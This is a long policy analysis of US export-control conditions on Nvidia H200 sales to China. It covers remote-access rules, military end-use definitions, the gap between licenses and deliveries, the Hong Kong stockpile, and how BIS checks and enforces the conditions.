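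How much visibility BIS gains also depends on whether the licensed chips replace smuggled ones. If a company buys 5,000 H200s legally instead of smuggling them, BIS learns about chips it would otherwise have missed. If the company buys the legal chips and keeps smuggling, the hidden supply is as large as before and the company has more total computing power. It could then rent the licensed chips to customers who pass every check and use the smuggled ones to serve barred customers.

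The conditions are therefore most useful as a source of leads. If an exporter submits a false list and an investigator later finds a barred company using the chips, BIS can use the list as evidence against the exporter or the buyer, which makes punishment easier but doesn't prevent the company from renting the chips.

### Rentals in other countries

The January conditions cover only chips exported to China or Macau under the new policy. Chinese companies can also rent chips elsewhere, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted such rentals with its remote-access rule. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the target as arrangements "involving data centers in third countries". BIS announced the rule while the cloud company Megaspeed was under scrutiny over alleged transfers of Nvidia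 chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed has opened an internal investigation led by outside lawyers, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

The new section of the EAR, 744.24, requires a license if the exporter knows that a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. For H200s, that means 758 chips:

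12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

BIS counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over connected sites. The control can also apply if a data center starts serving Chinese companies after the export. Morrison Foerster notes that data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license.

The January conditions have no such minimum, so a cloud company in Shanghai may not rent even one licensed H200 to a barred party. They are more permissive about ordinary Chinese customers, whom the exporter only has to disclose.

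Section 744.24 applies worldwide, so it may overlap with the January policy. The Shanghai company's 5,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 79 million, more than six times the limit. The exporter already needs a license for them, but it should ask BIS whether the new section changes how officials review the application.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Both rules control the movement of chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control their rental. According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS could require licenses for remote access to controlled items and penalize violations.

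Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) says that, under the bill, remote access occurs when a foreign person uses a network to access an item that is under US jurisdiction and located elsewhere. The person must know about the remote access or at least be negligent about it. The bill doesn't name any chips or countries, so nothing would change for cloud customers until BIS wrote regulations.

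Those regulations could cover two kinds of rental that the current rules handle poorly. First, a data center in Virginia can buy H200s without an export license and rent them to a company in Beijing, and neither the January conditions nor section 744.24 prevents this. Second, BIS could make the Hefei company's use of the chips in Shanghai itself a violation, without having to show that the exporter or the cloud company broke a promise, although collecting a fine from the Hefei company would probably be harder.

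The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, a day before BIS released the H200 rule. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The IAPS paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports giving BIS the power to control remote access but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

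An earlier version of the bill, introduced in September 2024, stalled in the Senate. As of July 30, 2026, the current version was still awaiting a Senate vote, according to Freshfields. Freshfields thought Congress might attach it to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, but it is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders now plan to attach. If it is still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

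A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on June 26, 2026, to stop China from what Gottheimer called "simply renting what they can't buy". A provider in Shanghai would have little reason to report a suspicious customer, though an American one might.

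## The ban on military use

A Chinese cloud company can't screen its customers without knowing whom to keep out. The fourth certification, paragraph (dd)(1)(iv), answers that. In it, the exporter confirms to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that:

- the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence end use or end user;
- they are not for work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for anyone who does such work;
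- no party to the deal is on the Entity List or under the sanctions that section 744.8 of the EAR covers;
- nobody on either list, and no military or military-intelligence end user, will get remote access to the chips.

The remote-access promise doesn't mention weapons programs. The next certification partly fills this gap, because the buyer's KYC procedures must guard against every use and user in paragraph (iv).

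### What counts as military or weapons use

The Bureau of Industry and Security took the military definitions from section 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations (*Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*), the military-intelligence definitions from section 744.22, and the weapons definitions from sections 744.2 to 744.4.

| Term | Plain meaning | Clear case | Borderline case |
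|---|---|---|---|
| Military end use | Building an item into military equipment, or using it to develop, make, run or repair such equipment | Training a target-recognition system for a combat drone | Training a translation program for an army headquarters |
| Military end user | The armed forces, national guard, national police and government intelligence agencies, plus anyone whose work is intended to support a military end use | The Chinese navy | A civilian university with a few military contracts |
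| Military-intelligence end use | Developing, making, running or repairing military equipment that supports a military intelligence organization | Software for a spy plane that military intelligence operates | A satellite-image program that military intelligence buys off the shelf |
| Military-intelligence end user | An intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed forces or national guard | The Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department | A military mapping unit that serves both intelligence officers and ordinary troops |
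| Nuclear end use | Work on nuclear explosives, and some work on reactors and fuel | Simulating a warhead | Designing a power reactor that may not come under international inspection |
| Missile end use | Work on rockets or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers | Designing a cruise missile | Designing a drone that flies 250 kilometers, or farther with a bigger battery |
| Chemical or biological weapons end use | Developing, making, stockpiling or using such weapons | Designing a nerve agent | Training a drug company's model to predict which compounds are poisonous |

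The EAR define military end use by reference to equipment on the US Munitions List, the American government's catalog of weapons and other defense articles, and some less sensitive military goods on the Commerce Department's own list. Payroll software is in neither group, so running payroll is not a military end use. An exporter still could not send H200s to the Chinese army for that purpose, because the army is a military end user whatever it does with the chips.

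Suppliers are harder to classify. A company that writes control software for combat drones is a military end user, but one that writes the army's payroll software probably isn't. Section 744.21 sets no minimum share of a company's business that must be military. It also doesn't specify whether a university with three military contracts among thousands of projects counts as a military end user, or whether only the laboratory doing the work does.

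Under section 744.3, eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, the missile definition includes space launch vehicles and reconnaissance drones, so it would cover a Chinese company that used H200s to design a rocket for weather satellites. It also includes drones whose range the exporter can't determine. Paragraph (iv) refers to section 744.3 without making an exception for satellite launchers, though an exporter might argue that the paragraph's words "weapons end use" exclude them.

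The two lists name particular organizations, and not all of them have military ties. BIS puts an organization on the Entity List when BIS has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organization threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, which had helped the government with surveillance in Xinjiang, has been on the Entity List since 2019. A company that iFlytek's executives own privately would be a borderline case.

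Section 744.8 covers people and companies whose assets the Treasury Department has blocked under certain programs, including those on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese trader whose assets the Treasury blocked for supplying Russia's war would clearly be covered. The rule is less clear for a company that appears only on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, to which the department added the internet company Tencent in January 2025. Paragraph (iv) doesn't mention that list, so a listing does not disqualify a buyer by itself, but it would give officials a reason to look closely.

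### What the exporter must know

Most of this ban predates the H200 policy. BIS has restricted exports for military end uses in China since 2007, and *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls* (2020) extended the restrictions to Chinese military end users. Under Section 744.21, officials must presume denial when an item that already needs a license, as the H200 does, is going to the Chinese military. An application to send H200s to the Chinese navy would therefore have met the same presumption even if BIS had left paragraph (iv) out of the January rule.

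The remote-access promise is the main addition, because the older bans restrict the movement of goods and BIS does not treat cloud rental as an export.

The older bans apply to an exporter that has "knowledge" that an item is intended, "entirely or in part", for a military purpose. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it if someone deliberately avoided learning the facts. The confirmation in paragraph (iv) is not qualified by knowledge. The exporter states as a fact that the chips are not for military use, so if the Shanghai cloud company had bought its 5,000 H200s for the navy, the statement would be false even if the exporter had made careful inquiries. BIS would probably take those inquiries into account when it set a penalty.

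Paragraph (iv) doesn't list the inquiries an exporter must make, but checking names against government lists is not enough. BIS publishes a Military End-User List, but under section 744.21 the list is not exhaustive, and exporters must judge unlisted organizations themselves. An exporter would have to look at the Shanghai company's owners, research partners and largest customers. The exporter could also search the contract notices the Chinese military publishes.

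### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into the modernization of its armed forces. Its predecessor, which Deng Xiaoping introduced in 1978, mostly encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. President Hu Jintao introduced the current policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defense policy. The government has used the term less in public in recent years, but its aims appear unchanged.

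CNAS argues that this policy "removes meaningful distinctions between private sector and military entities". Taken literally, that would make every Chinese buyer a military end user, and no exporter could honestly sign the confirmation. BIS evidently disagrees, since it has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s.

CNAS supports its argument with a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. The study reports that nearly three-quarters of the organizations that won multiple AI contracts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, were civilian firms with no self-reported state ownership.

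The study itself, by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, draws on 2,857 contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They used keyword searches and language models to find awards related to AI. They defined this broadly, so the data include drones, logistics systems and virtual reality as well as language models.
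2. They had language models extract the bidders, winners and prices from each notice, and checked a subset by hand.
3. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named the parent on its website. This left 338 organizations with at least two contracts, out of 1,560 that had won at least one.
4. They sorted the 338 into three groups, using what each organization published about itself and its business registration.

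| Group | Organizations | Total value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors (no self-reported state ownership) | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The values leave out contracts without a published price, which were more than a third of those that research institutions won.

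Nontraditional vendors made up 72 percent of the 338 organizations and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But state-owned enterprises won 63 percent of the money, while nontraditional vendors won 26 percent. Eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defense ties.

Not all of the vendors that CNAS calls "civilian" fit that description. Sichuan Tengden, which counts as nontraditional, sold the PLA a combat drone and has received large investments from two regional governments. Xi'an Lyncon advertises military drones that fly in swarms. An exporter could identify both as military end users by reading about their products. McFaul and colleagues write that many of the vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

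The study also cannot show how many civilian companies work for the military, because it starts with military suppliers and then identifies their owners. Even if all 243 vendors were ordinary private companies, they would be a tiny share of Chinese business. The data exclude classified contracts. The researchers do not claim that the data represent all of the PLA's AI purchases, or that the fusion policy brought in the new suppliers.

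The study found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions were not under US sanctions, so an exporter searching the government's lists would not have found them. East China Normal University won five of the contracts, although an Australian think tank that tracks Chinese universities' defense ties rated it low risk. Eight other universities with at least two contracts did not appear in that tracker.

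### Telling military work from civilian work

An exporter can sometimes identify a military customer but would have much more trouble identifying a military computation. One of East China Normal University's contracts was for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings, a capability that warehouse robots also need. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a follow-up study of what the PLA asks suppliers for, found requests for face recognition and deepfake detection tools, both of which banks use. The data and code used to train such a model on H200s would look similar whether the purpose was military or civilian, and neither the exporter nor BIS monitors the training.

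Contracts are better evidence because they name the customer and often the purpose. They are most useful for a company that sells mainly to the military. For a large technology company with many customers, a military contract shows that some of its work is military, but not which chips it used for that work.

The same difficulty would arise with American companies. CNAS notes that the Pentagon has contracts with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI worth a combined $800 million. If China applied the EAR's definition to American buyers, it could plausibly call Google a military end user. A strict reading of the definition would therefore exclude many leading AI companies in either country, while a lenient one would let a military supplier buy H200s by promising to use them only for its civilian business.

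### When the military uses a lawfully trained model

Suppose a civilian developer rents the Shanghai company's H200s and trains a general-purpose language model on them, and a year later the PLA starts using that model. Whether this breaches paragraph (iv) depends on how the PLA gets the model.

If the developer publishes the model's weights and the PLA downloads them and runs them on Huawei chips, this probably doesn't breach the ban on military use. The H200s were for civilian use, and the PLA never has access to them. The developer or the cloud company may still have broken the separate promise about transferring weights.

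If the PLA uses the model over the network and the model runs on the H200s in Shanghai, a breach is likely. The chips would be serving a military end user, and if the answers helped to operate a weapon, that would be a military end use as well. BIS forbids this kind of access to trained algorithms in a separate paragraph, so the cloud company would gain little by citing that paragraph to argue that using a model is different from having access to the chips.

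If the People's Liberation Army pays a Chinese developer to adapt an AI model on H200s to guide a combat drone, the chips are helping to develop military equipment, which is a military end use. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also treat a change of end use within a country as a transfer that can require a license, even if the chips stay where they are. The Chinese parties could therefore violate the EAR themselves.

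If someone later used the chips for military work, the exporter's confirmation that they were "not for" military use would still have been true when it was made, provided nobody was planning that work at the time. The promise about remote access covers the future, so it is broken if the PLA gets access a year later.

Downloading a published model is the easiest route for the PLA and the hardest for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to stop. Private contractors have already won PLA contracts to integrate models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. In its remote-access rule of November 2026, BIS warned that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. But paragraph (iv) is about who uses the chips, so the PLA could gain this military benefit from a published model without anyone breaching the paragraph.

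### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia answers these concerns by arguing that it makes no sense for China's military to depend on US technology. Jensen Huang said on CNN in July 2025 that the military could not rely on chips that Washington might restrict at any time, and that China already had plenty of computing power.

Some evidence suggests that the PLA may not need or want H200s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make chips equivalent to 880,000 H200s in 2026, and the PLA could presumably claim as many as it needed. The PLA's published AI contracts are also small. At the reported price of about $27,000 per chip, the average contract with a nontraditional vendor would buy six H200s. Beijing has discouraged even civilian companies from buying the chip, so a military planner would have good reason to avoid it.

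But the PLA could use H200s without depending on them. If the US government stopped further sales, the chips it already had would keep working, and so would any models trained on them. The PLA could run its weapons on Huawei chips and still benefit from using H200s in research, where losing access to new ones would be inconvenient but not dangerous.

Leong (2026), in *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University*, reports procurement records showing that a Chinese university with heavy ties to military research had acquired H200s. The purchase undercuts the idea that military researchers would avoid American chips on principle, though it doesn't show that the PLA depends on Nvidia and is weak evidence of total demand. Nvidia's argument is convincing for weapons that must work in a war, but much weaker for the research behind them.

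### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The September 2025 affiliates rule covers companies at least half owned by organizations that are on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, or under Treasury sanctions covered by section 744.8. BIS adds up the stakes of different listed owners, according to guidance on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations. A Chinese company owned 30 percent by one listed organization and 25 percent by another would therefore count as listed.

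The suspension of the rule under the trade truce began on November 10, 2025, and was due to end on November 9, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it through January 10, 2027. China matched this by extending its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations for two months from November 10, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

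The affiliates rule was therefore still suspended in December 2026, so the Hefei software company may still rent H200s for its own use even though its majority owner is listed, unless the company itself is a military end user.

The truce affected many companies. Alper and Lawder describe the suspended rule as one that barred shipments of American technology to thousands of Chinese firms. For many ordinary goods, the suspension meant that these firms could buy without a license again. For H200s they still needed one, so the effect was more limited:

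- **With the rule in force,** an exporter selling H200s to a listed company's subsidiary could not confirm that every party was off the Entity List. The application would face a presumption of denial.
- **During the suspension,** the exporter can truthfully confirm it unless BIS has listed the subsidiary by name. The application qualifies for case-by-case review if it meets the other conditions, although officials can still refuse it because of who owns the buyer.

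The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed approvals for nearly 880,000 chips, all of which BIS granted while the affiliates rule was suspended. Licensing records are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of those chips, if any, were for subsidiaries of listed companies.

Restoring the affiliates rule would not catch every connected company. A listed owner could avoid it by reducing its stake to 49 percent. The rule also covers only companies that a listed entity owns, so if BIS lists a research institute but not its state-owned parent group, the group's other subsidiaries are unaffected. iFlytek Digital, the nontraditional vendor with the most contracts in the CSET data, was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. The rule would not cover it on that basis unless the executives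 or their holding companies were also listed. Otherwise, an exporter would have to recognize it as a military end user from its 20 PLA contracts.

If the suspension ends on schedule, the change will also affect chips already in China. Paragraph (iv) forbids remote access by any party subject to the Entity List restrictions, and from January 11, 2027, that would include majority-owned subsidiaries. The Shanghai company would have to check the owners of its existing customers and cut off the Hefei company.

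## Licenses granted and chips delivered

BIS approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but public reports account for only a few tens of thousands of them in mainland China. Most of the gap is due to the Chinese government, which separately decides which chips may enter the country.

| Date in 2026 | US approvals | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| February | Nvidia receives a license for small amounts of H200s | None |
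| Mid-May | About ten Chinese companies have clearance | None |
| Mid-July | A unit of ZTE and two other companies join them | "Very few" |
| Mid-August | Press reports put allowances at up to 100,000 chips per company | About 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent |
| Early November | House committee discloses the approvals through May | About 10,000 each to several internet companies, with about 600,000 more in Hong Kong |
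| November 17 | No known change | Nvidia confirms that it has stopped shipping |

### US approvals

The companies with clearance by May included Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Tencent's approval confirms that being on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies does not disqualify a buyer.

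In July, AsiaOne reported that three more Chinese firms could buy Nvidia and AMD chips. One was a unit of ZTE, the telecoms equipment maker that pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. That brings the public count to about 13 companies. The real number may well be higher, because the report described the three only as "among the latest". Kessler told Congress that the Commerce Department had given it a confidential list of H200 applications and their status.

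The reported allowances don't quite match the total. In May, the press reported up to 75,000 chips per company, or at most 750,000 for ten companies, about 130,000 fewer than BIS had approved by the end of that month. In August, the Financial Times reported up to 100,000 per company, or at most a million for ten. Perhaps some buyers got more than others, or BIS had licensed companies that the press had not named. The committee's total may also include chips other than the H200.

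### Deliveries and revenue

On July 14, Kessler told the House committee that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents" had taken place. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

The first sizable deliveries became public on August 19, when Tom's Hardware relayed a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks". By early November, several major internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to one source in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but they come from different news organizations and give similar figures for each company.

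Nvidia's accounts are consistent with these numbers. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the quarter to July 26, or under $890 million. If the chips sold for the reported price of about $27,000 each, Nvidia shipped fewer than about 33,000.

For the following quarter, which ended on October 25, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-center revenue. If three Chinese companies had received 10,000 H200s each that quarter, the sales would have been worth about $810 million, or 0.75 percent of that revenue.

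In February and May, Nvidia left Chinese sales of data-center processors out of its revenue forecast for the next quarter. In August, Colette Kress, then the chief financial officer, said the forecast again excluded these sales and cited geopolitical uncertainty, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The November forecast of $130 billion also assumes no such revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

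Much less is public about AMD. The July approvals covered AMD's chips, but the House committee's total combines them with Nvidia's. Kessler's "H200s and equivalents" presumably included the MI325X, in which case AMD had delivered few or none by mid-July. AMD's later results don't show whether it delivered more. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports record data-center revenue of $8.5 billion in the third quarter, but that figure combines server processors with AI chips.

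AMD's allowance for China is small. IFP estimates it at 29,600 MI325Xs. If they sold for as much as H200s, they would bring in about $800 million, roughly 9 percent of AMD's data-center revenue for that quarter.

### Beijing's import restrictions

A US license allows a chip to leave the United States but does not entitle the buyer to bring it into mainland China. The week BIS released its rule, Chinese customs officials told customs agents that H200s were not permitted to enter, Reuters reported in January. Every purchase also needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, which decides case by case.

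Beijing had discouraged purchases of American chips before. In July 2025, weeks after the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the weaker H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from its H20 licenses.

Chinese officials relaxed the H200 restrictions slightly in the summer of 2026. The Information reported in July that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that the companies could get permission to buy limited quantities for training AI models. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what BIS had licensed by May. Officials wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

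This division of work makes sense from Beijing's point of view. Developers can train competitive models on American chips, while Huawei and other Chinese designers keep customers for inference. It also limits the damage if Washington stops the sales again, because companies can keep running their models on Chinese chips without new H200s.

Commercial pressure seems to have contributed to the change. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, the Chinese regulator gave in to pressure from ByteDance's TikTok as competition from American AI grew.

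Under the relaxation, most of each company's US-licensed allowance must stay outside mainland China, as James reported in August, and regulators directed buyers to Hong Kong. If a company with an allowance of 100,000 chips brought 10,000 into the mainland, it would have to put most of the other 90,000 in Hong Kong.

Hong Kong is one of the few places where a data center could satisfy both governments, because BIS counts it as part of China while Beijing treats it as outside the mainland. A data center there could comply even with the reported US license term confining the chips to China.

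Tom's Hardware and The Jerusalem Post both report that Hong Kong cannot supply enough power for the chips that Beijing wants to keep there. Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 90,000 chips would need about 115 megawatts before cooling. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would need about 765 megawatts.

Chinese companies have looked for other ways to get Nvidia hardware. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had come through intermediaries and indirect routes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export rules. At list price, the cards would cost more than $35 billion, over twice as much as 600,000 H200s at $27,000 each.

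### The Hong Kong stockpile under US law

Hong Kong lost its separate status under the EAR in December 2020, five months after President Trump ordered an end to the city's special treatment in response to Beijing's new national security law. An H200 flown from an American laboratory to a Hong Kong warehouse therefore counts as an export to China as soon as it leaves the United States, even if it never reaches the mainland. The EAR would probably lead to the same result if Hong Kong were still a separate destination, because they treat goods in transit as exports to their destination country.

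Moving the chip from the Hong Kong warehouse to the same buyer's data center in Shenzhen should not require another US license, unless the original license restricts it to a particular site. Selling it to another Chinese company would require one because the end user would change. Either way, Chinese customs treats the move to Shenzhen as an import because Hong Kong is a separate customs territory.

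The stockpile greatly affects estimates of how much of the 50 percent cap exporters have used. CNAS estimates that the cap allows them to send 850,000 H200s. They have used about 70 percent of that if all 600,000 chips left the United States under license, but a few percent if one counts only the chips known to be on the mainland.

The 600,000 chips may not all have gone through the United States, however. If Kessler was right on July 14 that very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, nearly all of the stockpile must have arrived in the 115 days before the Reuters story of November 6, at an average of more than 5,000 chips a day. That is possible, because in August Nvidia was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and Chinese regulators were already pointing buyers to Hong Kong.

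The tariff makes such a move harder to explain. At a declared value of $27,000 per chip, Nvidia would have owed about $4 billion in duty on 600,000 H200s, with no refund if Beijing never let them in. Shipping them straight from Taiwan would have avoided the duty, but those shipments would still have needed a US license, and the January policy does not cover them. The export declarations companies file with the US government would show which route the chips took, but they are confidential.

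Nvidia probably had not sold most of the stockpile by late October. In August, it forecast total revenue of $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no sales of data-center processors to China, and its actual revenue was $115.8 billion. Even if the entire $7.8 billion difference had come from H200s, that would be only about 290,000 chips at $27,000 each. Much of the stockpile may therefore still belong to Nvidia or its distributors. That would not change the chips' status under the EAR, because a company can export goods before it sells them.

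### What kept deliveries low

From December 2025 to February 2026, the US licensing process alone was enough to prevent deliveries. BIS did not publish the rule until mid-January, a national security review then held up sales, and Nvidia was still disputing the draft license terms in early February. Beijing's customs instructions would have stopped the chips in January anyway, so faster licensing would probably not have helped.

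From then until July, the evidence increasingly suggests that Beijing was holding up deliveries. Nvidia had a license in February and purchase orders in March, and about ten customers had clearance by mid-May, but no chips had arrived. Nvidia was still uncertain about the licensed sales when it reported results in May, according to *nvidia q1 fy2027 earnings conference call*, a summary on the investor site moomoo. The laboratory test may also have added some delay in these months.

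The evidence that Beijing held up deliveries is much stronger for August to early November. If the chips in Hong Kong had left under license, they had already passed every US check, and the people who spoke to Reuters said they were waiting for China to approve large-scale imports. Deliveries also began soon after Chinese officials offered limited permission in July, with no major change in US policy toward the H200 at the time.

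The tariff explains little, because Nvidia absorbed it and Chinese buyers did not pay more. The company also restarted H200 production in March, two months after the duty took effect. Kress did say in August that H200 shipments were reducing Nvidia's overall profit margin, which gave the company a reason to prefer other customers. But buyers in China would probably have paid a higher price if they could have imported the chips freely. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan there, about three times as much as a year earlier. That is roughly $100,000 per chip, including the rest of the server.

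The US license terms may also have influenced Beijing's decision, since Beijing has little reason to welcome a requirement that Chinese cloud companies report their customers to Washington. Reuters attributes Beijing's restrictions to concern about dependence on US technology and does not mention the license terms, so this is only a plausible additional motive.

US licensing would have become the tighter limit on shipments if Beijing had opened the market, because companies had applied to ship far more chips than BIS approved.

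### After Nvidia stopped shipping

Nvidia's own decision to stop sending H200s to China, which Kress confirmed on November 17, has also kept deliveries down. The company's reasons are unclear. Beijing's refusal to admit the chips would be enough to explain the decision commercially, but Nvidia was also under political pressure at home. Also on November 17, its board announced a committee of independent directors and outside advisers to oversee national security and export controls, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the results call. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive five days earlier.

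The licenses may outlast the halt. BIS licenses normally run for four years, so Nvidia could resume shipments under the existing ones if it changed its mind and BIS did not revoke them. Chinese companies that own chips in Hong Kong could also bring them to the mainland without a new shipment from Nvidia, if Beijing and the license allowed it.

Nvidia may find other customers for any chips it still owns. Kress said on the November call that cloud companies were renewing some multi-year rental contracts for Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, at up to twice the original price.

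## How the conditions are checked and enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check the conditions before it grants a license, before the chips ship and after they arrive in China. It has the most leverage before shipment, when the exporter still has the chips and needs the government's approval. After delivery, BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect them. Because few chips have reached the mainland, most of the public evidence is about how BIS chose the buyers, and some of it looks bad for the agency.

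### Checks before the chips leave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally reviews each application with the Defense, State and Energy departments, so officials can compare an exporter's claims with what US intelligence agencies know about the buyer. BIS also says in paragraph (dd) that it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, "using any methods it deems appropriate."

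The phrase about methods adds little to BIS's powers, because an agency that can refuse a license can already demand documents from the applicant. The word "routinely" could matter more, since it commits BIS to checking as standard practice. But BIS does not define which parts are relevant, set a schedule or promise to publish the results. For the 5,000 H200s bound for the Shanghai cloud company, officials could ask Nvidia's largest US customers how many chips they received and look up the cloud company's owners in China's company register. Before deciding on the license, they could also ask to inspect the data center, which BIS calls a pre-license check.

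Paragraph (dd) does not require BIS to read or approve the laboratory's certificate before the chips leave, so the exporter can file it and ship the same day. Customs officers can still stop the shipment. Tom's Hardware points out that Customs and Commerce inspectors can trace the chips because every one passes through the United States. Once the crates leave the US airport, American officials need permission to open them.

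### Records and visits after export

Part 762 of the EAR requires exporters to keep records of a transaction for five years and to produce them on request. Nvidia's would include its contracts, payment records and correspondence with the buyer about customer screening. BIS can subpoena these records if Nvidia refuses to produce them. But the records of who logged in to the H200s are in Shanghai, where an American subpoena has little force and Chinese data law may forbid the company that holds them to comply.

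BIS's main tool abroad is the end-use check, in which an officer visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as the license describes. In China, these visits follow an understanding that the two governments reached in 2004. BIS sends a request to China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visit and sends its own officials along. Beijing therefore has to agree to each check and get the company to admit the officer, both soon enough for the visit to be useful.

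For years, China's commerce ministry often didn't allow BIS to carry out end-use checks. In October 2022, BIS announced that if a foreign government held up a check for 60 days, it would start adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes trade with American suppliers harder. After another 60 days, it would start moving the company to the Entity List. The threat worked quickly, and by December 2022 the ministry had allowed enough visits for BIS to take about two dozen Chinese organizations off the Unverified List. Repeating the threat over H200s would be riskier during a trade truce, because Beijing would probably treat new listings as a breach.

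An end-use check works well for confirming where hardware is. The Shanghai company's chips fill 625 servers. An officer could count these in a day and check the serial numbers against Nvidia's records, if Nvidia kept them. The officer could not see what the chips had computed the month before, and would need the company's login records to learn who had rented them.

Advance notice of inspections is another weakness, because a company that had lent 100 servers to a military institute could bring them back before the visit. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger without legal training, makes this point about the inspections in a pending bill and argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. BIS does not appear to have announced a check on any H200 buyer.

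### Penalties and whom they reach

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the government can impose the following maximum penalties for each violation:

- **Civil:** about $374,000 (the 2025 figure, which rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS generally does not have to prove intent.
- **Criminal:** a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the violation was willful.

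Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is also a crime under a general statute, punishable by up to five years in prison. BIS can revoke a license without notice and can issue a denial order that bars a company from taking part in exports of American goods.

At the illustrative price of $25,000 per chip, the Shanghai shipment is worth $125 million, so a false certification could cost the exporter up to $250 million. Nvidia's data-center business took in $250 million about every five hours in the quarter to October 2026. A denial order would hurt Nvidia far more, but BIS is unlikely to issue one against a company so important to the US economy. The realistic threats are the loss of the Chinese licenses, which have earned Nvidia little so far, and criminal liability for individual employees.

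US authorities can easily enforce the law against exporters because these companies have offices, bank accounts and staff in the United States. They can also enforce it against some middlemen, such as Lenovo, which may sell H200s under Nvidia's license and has a large American business it would not want to lose.

Fines and criminal charges are hard to enforce against a Shanghai cloud company with no American assets. BIS could fine the company for reselling the chips, but it would have no practical way to collect, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. BIS can still cut the company off from American goods by putting it on the Entity List or issuing a denial order.

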